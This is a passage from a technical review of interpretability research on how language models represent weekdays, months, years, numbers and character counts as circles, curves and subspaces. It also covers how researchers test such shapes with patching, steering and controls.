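The paper counts features and concludes that blocks allow more compact changes to the noun and the image patches than the SAE does. Counting coordinates reverses this conclusion, because the SAE changed fewer of them in all three places. The SAE also worked considerably better on the image patches.

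Blocks did better than SAE latents when a real robot carried out the whole task. The researchers kept the changes to the noun in place while the robot tried to put an object in a basket. With blocks, the robot went for the substituted object in all 60 trials and completed the task in 56. With SAE latents, it went for the substituted object in 53 of 60 trials and completed the task in 45. Four of the robot's seven wrong choices with SAE latents came from one of the six substitutions, towel to mouse, so the size of the advantage may depend on the objects.

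Some of the blocks look reducible. In one, which represents the robot's gripper, the points form an X. Each arm of the X corresponds to one side of the gripper and has its own SAE latent. If the arms are straight, the X is a mixture of two one-dimensional features by Engels and colleagues' definition, and the SAE has divided it correctly.

Another block was active at 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and at none of 25 successful grasps. The researchers used it to find similar moments in a large collection of robot demonstrations, then retrained the model without training it on the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. When they closed the gripper before it had reached the object, the retrained model took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the original model. Without this disturbance, the retrained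 model completed the task in every trial.

Other ways of choosing the same amount of data had smaller effects, with average reopening times between 3.5 and 5.7 seconds, so the block was useful for finding training data that mattered for this behaviour. Several SAE latents tile the same cone-shaped feature, but the researchers did not try selecting data with them, so the experiment does not show that a block was necessary.

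## Interventions on circles and other shapes

Researchers have most often tested whether a language model's answers depend on a subspace by intervening on the weekday and month circles, because calendar questions have known answers that should change predictably when a point on the circle moves.

### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues used prompts whose answer is a weekday, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and prompts whose answer is a month, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They combined every weekday with durations of one to seven days, and every month with durations of one to twelve months.

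| Model | Correct weekdays (of 49) | Correct months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Mistral and Llama do much better than GPT-2, but they fail when the same sums appear as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

To locate the circle in each layer, the researchers took the activations at the day's token and kept the top five principal components. They then fitted a linear map, the circular probe, to place each day as close as possible to its point on an idealized weekday circle. In a prompt about Monday, they could then set the two circle coordinates to the ideal point for Thursday. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, because other copies of "Monday" in the vector might otherwise have influenced the answer.

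In early layers, intervening on the circle changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than swapping all five principal components and leaving the rest in place. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Seven day averages vary in at most six dimensions, so a circular probe fitted to five components could place the days roughly on a circle in almost any order. Another experiment avoids this problem by starting from the plane that SAE clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. A linear map from one plane to another can rotate and stretch the seven points but cannot reorder them. With the SAE plane, the logit of the target answer ended up 2.01 above that of the original answer on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe fitted to five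 components.

The SAE plane also transferred better to neighbouring layers. Using it in layer 6 put the target answer ahead by 2.32. The probe fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect in layer 6 and left the two answers tied.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points that no weekday produces. They tried a grid of positions in the plane, from the circle's centre out to twice its radius, and recorded which day received the highest logit. In layer 5 of Mistral, the day with the highest logit depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

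### What a successful patch establishes

If patching a subspace changes the model's answer, later layers must depend on something in that subspace. But the subspace may still contain several separate features. For example, the plane spanned by "written in French" and "mentions a dog" would pass the same test, because replacing both coordinates would change both the language and whether a dog is mentioned.

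Changing the coordinates separately gives more information. In the French-and-dog plane, each coordinate changes only one property. In the weekday plane, replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's moves the point from (1.00, 0.00) to (−0.90, 0.00), whose angle is halfway between Thursday's and Friday's, so neither coordinate controls a separate property. The grid experiment varied both coordinates freely and the answer followed the angle, which makes it better evidence for a joint representation than the swaps between days.

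Even so, the grid doesn't rule out seven separate detectors, one for each day. It shows only the top-scoring day at each point, so any result would divide the plane into regions with one day each.

The size of a successful subspace is also only an upper limit on the size needed to change the answer. If a plane is enough, so is any larger subspace that contains it. Engels and colleagues averaged out everything except the circle, so their patches show that the circle is sufficient but don't show that the model relies on it when other copies of the day are available.

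The steering experiments by Dalili and Mahdavi show that an intervention on a subspace can succeed without testing the position within it. They used SASA, their subspace-aware autoencoder, to select one eight-dimensional group for months and one for weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Each prompt repeated a sentence and stopped before the repeated name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They either removed the group's subspace from the activation at the first "Monday", or replaced that word with an unrelated noun and added a steering vector there. They then measured the total probability of all weekday names or, for month prompts, all month names.

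| Prompt and intervention | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Name present, no intervention | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Name present, subspace removed | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Unrelated noun, no intervention | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Unrelated noun, steering vector added at double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |

Removing random subspaces of the same size, or the subspaces of other groups, lowered the probabilities by less than two percentage points. Steering vectors from other groups and random vectors of equal length had much smaller effects than the chosen vectors. The weekday vector raised the probability of weekday names even in sentences that call for a month, such as "The contract ends in", where the probability rose from 0.1% to 43.4%.

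But the steering vector was an average over all the names in the category. The average of seven evenly spaced points on a circle is the circle's centre, so most of the information about the specific day should cancel out, leaving a direction for "weekday" in general. The outcome measure also did not depend on which name the model chose. These experiments show that the groups affect whether the model produces a month or a weekday, an effect a single direction could also have. Dalili and Mahdavi separately report that moving activations around the two rings changes Mistral's calendar predictions, which is closer to the test by Engels and colleagues.

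### Positions between the days

If later layers use the angle as a continuous quantity, points between two days should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues plotted how "very early" and "very late" shift a day's position on Mistral's weekday circle, but did not test whether these shifts affect the output.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the day's activation along the curve in equal steps. In layer 2, this changed the model's output little near each day's average and rapidly in between.

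They also measured how strongly a small change in layer 2 affects the activation in layer 28. Earlier work had found that networks are less sensitive to small changes near naturally occurring activations. Around the weekday ring, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. These regions of low sensitivity extended beyond the ring like spokes, which fits the finding in Mistral that the angle determines the day.

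A step-like response might arise only because the vocabulary has seven weekday names and nothing between them. The researchers therefore avoided prompts that ask for a weekday. In the prompts they used instead, weekday names had only about 2% of the probability at the position where the output was measured, compared with 74% in arithmetic prompts. When they excluded weekday names from the output, the seven-part pattern weakened but did not disappear.

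Gupta and colleagues then looked for meanings that might fill the gaps between weekdays. They tested time of day with 22 clock times in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Later times moved the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

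They tested these shifts with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted. An equally large move along the part of the early-to-late shift outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays on the ring.

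Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mainly moved the activation along a day's spoke rather than into the gap between the two days. Across tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters. Different contexts shifted all seven together but did not rotate them around the ring.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, view continuous movement more favourably. They fitted curves through weekday and month activations and found that distances along them roughly matched distances between the model's output distributions. They recommend steering along such curves as the principled way to intervene. The two results are compatible because Wurgaft and colleagues steered close to the output, where Gupta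 and colleagues also saw a smoother response when they steered in layer 28. An activation in such a late layer largely represents the coming prediction, so moving it from one day to the next may only blend two answers.

The results from early layers fit seven separate states in a shared plane better than they fit a continuous variable. If so, the plane stores the days of the week compactly, but seven directions could describe what later layers read from it just as well.

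*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits a three-dimensional curve of years in each layer, using the release dates of songs, films and books. Adding the vector for a chosen year sometimes made the model complete the prompt with that year, usually without preventing it from giving a sensible answer. Because the intervention added this vector without first removing the original year, it tests whether points on the curve can influence the answer, not whether the model uses the whole curve as one variable.

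### August as the number eight

The experiments so far changed the starting day or month but did not examine how the model adds the duration to it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. One might expect it to rotate the circle instead, as small networks trained on modular addition do.

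The researchers located the addition with distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace so that patching it has the same effect as changing a chosen variable. If the variable is the starting month, for example, copying the subspace's contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the second answer from June to December. The researchers trained separate subspaces, with up to 16 dimensions, for the starting value, the duration and the answer in each of four tasks: months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

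At the last token of month prompts, just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the starting month gave the expected answer in 93% of held-out cases, and patching the duration did so in 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer now worked in 85% of cases. Results for the other tasks changed at the same place, which suggests that the addition happens in layer 18.

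If the model rotated the month circle there, the answer should appear on a circle in the same place. Circular probes like those used by Engels and colleagues found the starting month's circle at the month's own token throughout the network. At the last token, they did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The missing circle in earlier layers is not conclusive on its own, because the probes searched only the top five principal components and could have missed a circle with little variance.

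Patching between tasks gives stronger evidence. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a month prompt tended to make the model answer "February". For months, the patch worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. It worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks.

In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14. Such patches produced the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting outputs that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. They never made the model output a month. Month questions with the same answer also produced different numbers, such as 3 or 15 for March, depending on the sum. Because 3 and 15 are the same point on a twelve-month circle, a position on that circle could not distinguish these sums.

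The model's mistakes fit this account. On month questions, it was always correct when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% correct when the sum was larger and had to wrap around. Rotation around a circle would not explain this gap, because it would not make December a special boundary. In 63% of patches from month questions that the model got wrong, the output was the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the addition had succeeded but the conversion had failed.

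Not every model shows this pattern of mistakes, however. In the earlier study, Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, although 78 of the 144 required wrapping around. Either it handles the conversion better or the different prompt helped. The errors therefore support the base-10 account for the model and prompts that Feucht and colleagues studied, but they are not a general test of it.

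### Planes for base-10 addition

The sums themselves lie on circles, but with different periods. A Fourier feature with period $T$ represents a number $n$ as

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

On a circle with a period of 10, adding 1 to a number rotates its point by 36 degrees, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position. Combining the positions from circles with different periods narrows down the number.

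| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° |
| 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 270° |

The numbers 4 and 14 have the same angle at periods 2, 5 and 10, but different angles at period 20. Short periods are still useful because they place neighbouring numbers far apart. Adding two numbers means adding their angles in each plane. For 6 and 8 at period 10, the angles are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504, or 144 after removing a full turn, which is the angle for 14.

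Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for these coordinates on ordinary addition and found clear signals for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the same probes to steer the model on calendar tasks. For example, moving the points from the angles for 7 to those for 6 should change the model's answer to "four months after March" from "July" to "June". On average, the steering shifted predictions towards the intended answers for months, weekdays and hours, even though the researchers hadn't trained the probes on any of these tasks.

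The steering required points ten times as far from the centre as the model's own. It worked well for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January". The researchers conclude that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation. The patches between tasks are better evidence for what the model normally does because they used activations at their natural strength. However, they covered larger subspaces and did not isolate the individual planes.

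The circuit that writes these features is small. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose outputs lie largely in the subspace for the answer to addition problems, and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These 28 include nearly all the neurons that met the same criterion for the calendar and clock tasks. The table gives the accuracy with all neurons intact, with only the 28 active in that MLP, and with the 28 set to zero. For the first three tasks, the table covers durations of up to one full cycle.

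| Task | All neurons | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Without the 28 neurons, accuracy remains above chance on every task, so the model has other ways to reach some answers. When only the 28 are active, most of the additional errors in ordinary addition involve two large numbers. The researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

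The neurons form groups, one for each period. Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the activation, which lets it combine the starting value with the duration. For example, in one neuron from the period-5 group, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the duration is one more than a multiple of five. Each neuron writes along its own fixed direction, and the contributions within a group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle.

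The group for period 2 needs only one coordinate instead of the usual two. For whole numbers, the sine is always zero at this period and the cosine is 1 or −1, so one direction is enough to distinguish odd from even. The model has two neurons for this, which write in opposite directions. Removing just these two shifts probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already described base-10 circles in ordinary addition. They model a number's representation as a helix, which combines circular coordinates with a coordinate that grows steadily. In the model they analyzed most closely, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turned the helices for the two inputs into a helix for their sum, which later layers used to produce the answer. They found a helix for the sum in three language models and concluded that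 all three use the clock procedure known from small networks. The helix is weaker evidence for that exact procedure, since different procedures could produce the same helix. Feucht and colleagues extend the findings to questions that contain months, weekdays and hours, and trace the addition to particular neurons.

These results are consistent with those of Engels and colleagues, who patched the day at its own token, before the model had copied it to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at that token, and patching the whole activation there stopped working at about the same layers, 15 to 17. The circle can thus supply the starting day or month, while the addition happens later, at another token and in other planes. But the newer work shows that, for Llama-3.1-8B, we cannot infer from a twelve-month circle that the model adds by moving around it.

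Copying the plane is not enough to convert one representation to the other. To add in base 10, the model must represent, among other things, whether a month's number is odd or even. Odd and even months alternate around the circle, so a linear function of the circle's two coordinates cannot separate them, because it can only be high on one continuous arc and low on the rest. The model must therefore either convert the position on the circle with a nonlinear step or take the number from another part of the activation. Engels and colleagues could change the answers by intervening on the circle even when they averaged out the rest of the activation, so the two models they tested must be able to convert the position.

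The results for weekdays are less tidy than those for months, perhaps because people have no single convention for numbering weekdays. Patches between tasks worked best when the researchers assumed that Monday is 5, while Fourier steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers call their weekday analysis "messy" and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They are confident that weekdays use the same neurons, because removing those neurons cuts accuracy from 92% to 41%.

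The full analysis covers only one model and questions that ask for a later day, month or hour. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions about earlier dates or the distance between two dates, and they did not establish how the model converts 14 to February. Within those limits, the result changes which subspaces count as units of the computation. Like the month circle, most of the Fourier features need two coordinates, but their periods come from the number system rather than the calendar.

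### Counting characters in a line

Text in code, emails and old documents often has a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a language model has to track how many characters the line contains, although its input tokens don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would need ten more with its space and full stop. The model correctly starts a new line.

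The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. But a linear probe can also predict the count closely from a single direction ($R^2$ = 0.985), so the case for a multidimensional feature rests on what the model does with the count.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, within those six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The researchers warn that removing a subspace can also damage unrelated features stored in superposition with it, but they consider this less likely here because the count is active at almost every token, which leaves little room for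 other features to share the subspace.

The weights show how the model uses the curve. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying their activations by learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results. Some heads in Claude compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines. Their matrices twist the curve for character count relative to the curve for line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore largest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

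A simplified version with a circle shows why this takes more than one dimension. Suppose a count of $n$ lies at an angle of $2n$ degrees and a width of $k$ at $2k$ degrees. A head that rotates the count by 10 degrees computes the dot product $\cos(2(n + 5 - k)°)$, which is largest when five characters remain. It is 1 at 35 characters out of 40 and 0.34 at 60 out of 100. If both numbers were only lengths along a single direction, the dot product would be $nk$, which is 1,400 in the first case and 6,000 in the second, even though the second line of text has much more room left.

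The extra dimensions also improve resolution. To keep 150 counts well apart on a single ray, the model would need extremely long vectors for high counts. A curve can separate neighbouring counts with vectors of similar length.

The output of a single head is not enough to determine how many characters remain. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets and are sensitive in different ranges. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum of these outputs is a curve whose first two principal components explain 92% of the variance. Interventions on this two-dimensional subspace changed the model's prediction of a line break.

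Finally, the model has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It stores these two quantities separately, in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

The evidence that the character count works as a multidimensional unit is stronger than the evidence for the weekday circle, because the analysis includes the weights that read the count. The attention heads transform the whole curve, and the same rule works for different line widths. This evidence still does not make the curve the only correct description. Gurnee and colleagues began with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features across several layers, and found ten features for the count. Each responds to a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at a time. As the count moves from one range to the next,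 activation shifts gradually between neighbouring features, which reproduces the curve with slight kinks.

The researchers regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. An attention head's action can be described as interactions between pairs of features or as a twist of the curve. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the list of interactions is longer, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not keep dividing the curve more finely. Some features did also split by line width.

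The simpler description was harder to find because the researchers did not at first know which quantities to look for. Their first attempts, with patching and one-dimensional probes, made little progress. They identified the character count and the line width from the crosscoder's features, and only then could they construct the curves. This approach works when a feature family follows a known numerical variable. For more complex concepts, they say, researchers still need methods that find such structures automatically.

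## Shapes that come from data statistics or from the method of analysis

Models much simpler than language models also place the months on a circle, so finding the circle in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it. A word-embedding model, such as word2vec from 2013, gives each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. It has no later layers and does no calendar arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues built such vectors from English Wikipedia and found the months on a circle in calendar order (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). They left "May" out when computing the principal components because its other meaning distorts its vector.

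### Circles from word co-occurrence

Karkada and colleagues start with how often two words occur near each other compared with chance. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, the comparison is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

In a matrix of word co-occurrence statistics, the entry for a pair of words is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they appear together more often than chance predicts. Training a word-embedding model amounts roughly to finding the main eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and that coordinate is multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

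The central assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, so the entry for January and February is the same as the entry for June and July. This is close to true in Wikipedia.

The same argument works for the days of the week. Suppose the entries are 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. Take the first coordinates from the idealized weekday circle and multiply them by Monday's row of the matrix:

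$$1.00 + 0.6(0.62 + 0.62) + 0.3(-0.22 - 0.22) + 0.2(-0.90 - 0.90) = 1.25$$

Tuesday's row gives 0.78, which is 1.25 times Tuesday's own coordinate of 0.62. The other days work the same way, because

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) + \cos(\theta - \varphi) = 2\cos\varphi\cos\theta$$

The two days at a given distance on either side of a day always add up to a fixed multiple of that day's coordinate. The same is true of the sines, so the cosines and sines are both eigenvectors, with the same eigenvalue. Waves that go around two or three times per week are eigenvectors too. With $k$ turns per week, the eigenvalue is

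$$\lambda_k = 1 + 1.2\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7} + 0.6\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{7} + 0.4\cos\tfrac{6\pi k}{7}$$

| Turns per week | Eigenvalue | Variance in the cosine and sine together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 11% |

PCA would therefore show the seven days on a circle in its first two components. The co-occurrence numbers alone determine their order. If the entries were 0.6 for days two apart, 0.3 for days three apart and 0.2 for neighbours, the order around the circle would be Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

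The faster waves bend the circle into additional dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found that the months form a saddle when plotted in three dimensions. This may explain why the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B also vary along a third component.

One test of the theory used a language model, Gemma 2 2B, with prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The activations for the months formed a circle, and the similarities between them matched the predicted pattern well. The activations for the years from 1700 to 2020, which do not repeat, formed an open curve, also as predicted. However, the proofs cover only word embeddings, so the evidence for Gemma is that the observed shapes resemble the predicted ones.

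The month circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. When the researchers set every month-to-month co-occurrence entry to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, 1,000-dimensional word embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, because other words supplied the missing information. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. These tests covered only word embeddings, so they do not show how a language model trained on altered text would behave.

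### Correlated features that share space

A network that stores features in superposition can also get a circle from its data. Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that small networks place correlated features close together, and keep only their principal component when very few dimensions are available. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with correlations from real text. They represented each Wikipedia passage as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which words it contained, then trained autoencoders to compress the lists and reconstruct them through a ReLU.

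When features are correlated, some of the overlap between them helps, whereas in the usual account of superposition overlap is noise that the ReLU has to remove. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a December direction that partly points towards Christmas improves the reconstruction on average. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, this kind of overlap put the months on a circle in the first two principal components.

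Each month in this experiment is a separate on/off feature with its own direction. A linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.98), which would be impossible if the twelve directions all lay in one plane. The circle is only the most prominent part of how twelve one-dimensional features are arranged, so a circle in a PCA plot does not by itself show that a model has a two-dimensional feature.

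The arrangement of features also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

Correlations in the data cannot explain every circular feature. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so no pair is more common than another. Prieto and colleagues say that networks trained on such tasks have value-coding features, which represent a quantity such as a cosine or a coordinate because the task requires it. They contrast these with presence-coding features, which only record whether something is there. They tested the idea on modular addition and on a network that gives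 the compass direction from one US city to another.

| Change to the embeddings | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 100% |
| Keep only the value-coding subspace | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Remove the value-coding subspace | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The researchers suggest checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. If it does not, the task probably produced it. A match does not show whether the network uses the shape, because a network can compute with a shape that came from its data. The researchers did not test this distinction between data-produced and task-produced shapes on a pretrained language model.

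### Arcs without a loop

Data with an order but no cycle can produce waves as well. Suppose a network has four on/off features, each with its own perpendicular direction, for temperatures above 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees. PCA gives five temperatures these coordinates:

| Temperature | Active features | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5° | 0 | −0.97 | −0.44 |
| 5° | 1 | −0.60 | 0.17 |
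| 15° | 2 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 25° | 3 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 35° | 4 | 0.97 | −0.44 |

The first component follows half a cosine wave and the second a full one, so the points form an arch. The separability index in the plane of these two components is 1.5 bits, well above the 0.5-bit threshold that Engels and colleagues used in their examples. A researcher who looked only at this plane could mistake four one-dimensional features for one two-dimensional feature.

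Statisticians call this pattern a horseshoe, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained it using the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed and applied a formula that compresses large distances. They then used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places points to reproduce the distances between them. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

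The researchers proved that this happens even if the members of a party are evenly spaced along a straight line from left to right. The first coordinate is then approximately a sine wave and the second a cosine wave. With exact distances, the method would have recovered the straight line. Their formula for the distances contains the same exponential function that Karkada and colleagues use for historical years.

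PCA only rotates the points, so an arch in a PCA plot reflects a real bend in the activations. But it is a mistake to interpret the second component as a second property, or the waves as evidence of a cycle. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) gives a similar warning to neuroscientists, who use PCA to look for patterns in recordings of brain activity.

A cycle should close, whereas a horseshoe has two separate ends. Days and months form closed cycles, but the "circle" that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 for the years of the twentieth century is more doubtful, because 1999 is not followed by 1900.

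Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, examined the same years in three dimensions and found a winding curve. They argue that such bends may help a network because each layer applies linear maps to the previous layer's output. In the temperature example, if the temperatures lay along a straight line, no linear function of position could be highest for mild weather, but the arch's second component is highest at 15 degrees.

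Modell and colleagues also prove that if the similarity of nearby activations depends only on how close their values are, then length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. For years in GPT-2, length along the curve did not match distance in calendar years, but it closely matched distance on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose the scale after calendar years had failed to fit, so it needs testing on other models. The uneven spacing also conflicts with the assumption that similarity depends only on the interval between two years, so that assumption may hold only approximately.

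### Orthogonality in made-up hierarchies

Sometimes a method of analysis produces most of a shape by itself. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) represent a category such as "mammal" by a vector. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, then forms a polytope, a solid with one corner for each alternative. Their theory predicts that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found angles close to 90 degrees.

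Their analysis takes the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens and whitens them, which means applying a linear map that gives them equal variance in every direction. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on categories that should not have this structure. They reported perpendicular vectors for joy and sadness, and both perpendicular vectors and polytopes for categories of randomly chosen words. The same patterns appeared when they replaced the model's token vectors with random ones.

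If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and every hierarchy would then pass the test. For example, a nonsense category could contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", with "dog" as its only subcategory. With one axis per token, the category's vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the subcategory's is (1, 0, 0). The step between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is exactly perpendicular to the category's vector. Gemma has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so the result is no longer exact, but Golechha and colleagues argue that it still holds approximately. Polytopes are even easier to obtain, since any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane.

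In the comments on *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, an earlier version of the critique, one of the criticized researchers pointed out that the plot for joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine between "sadness" and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from perpendicular. But the researcher also conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and Park and colleagues added several.

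The right angles disappeared in a baseline that replaced each category's parent with a random category, but remained in one that shuffled the token vectors among the words. Part of the effect therefore came from word overlap, because every word in a subcategory also belongs to its parent. Estimating each category from its own random 70% of words, to remove this overlap, made the right angles disappear for the shuffled vectors but not for the real ones.

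This last control is good evidence that the right angles partly reflect meaning. The critics accepted that the new shuffling controls were much better but were still concerned about what the method means for steering models. The polytopes have weaker support. According to the reply, they follow from the definition, though in practice the words are somewhat scattered around the corners.

### Controls for a proposed feature

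The disputes over these shapes suggest four controls, each of which addresses a different alternative explanation:

- Shuffled labels show whether the method would find the shape in any data. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring direction and starting point, so an unsupervised method is unlikely to find the calendar order by chance. A probe trained to place the days in that order needs this control much more.
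- A random network shows whether training matters. If the shape survives in a network with random weights, it comes from the inputs or the analysis.
- Held-out words and prompts reveal overfitting. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to read the year from word embeddings, using 60 years for training. With 60 components, the probes fitted those years almost perfectly, but their error on other years reached a peak.
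- A causal test, such as activation patching, shows whether the model uses the shape. Repeating it with other subspaces of the same size, or with equally large moves in other directions, shows whether the effect is specific.

Passing the first three controls would show that a circle is a real property of the trained model, but the circle could still come from word co-occurrence.

### Origin and use

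Co-occurrence alone can produce a circle of months, so we should expect to find one in a language model whether or not the model uses it. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it. GPT-2, for example, has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic.

A shape that comes from data statistics can still be a feature. Training adapts later layers to whatever information earlier layers provide, and a circle identifies the month equally well whatever produced it. In Mistral 7B, changing the point on the circle changes the answer, and that result does not depend on why the circle formed. Karkada and colleagues themselves expect models to use these shapes, and they treat a shape's origin and its role in the computation as separate research questions.

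A shape that the data's symmetry does not predict is stronger evidence about computation. If the co-occurrence of month names depends only on their distance around the year, it produces waves that fit into twelve months a whole number of times, with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months. Llama-3.1-8B adds months using periods of 5 and 10, which are not among these. The symmetry of the month names therefore cannot explain the planes with those two periods, although the statistics of ordinary numbers might.

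## Neurons compared directly with directions and subspaces

Most studies of multidimensional features compare subspaces with single directions and leave neurons out. However, researchers have described the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, as neurons, as SAE latents and as a single block.

### Three descriptions of the same curves

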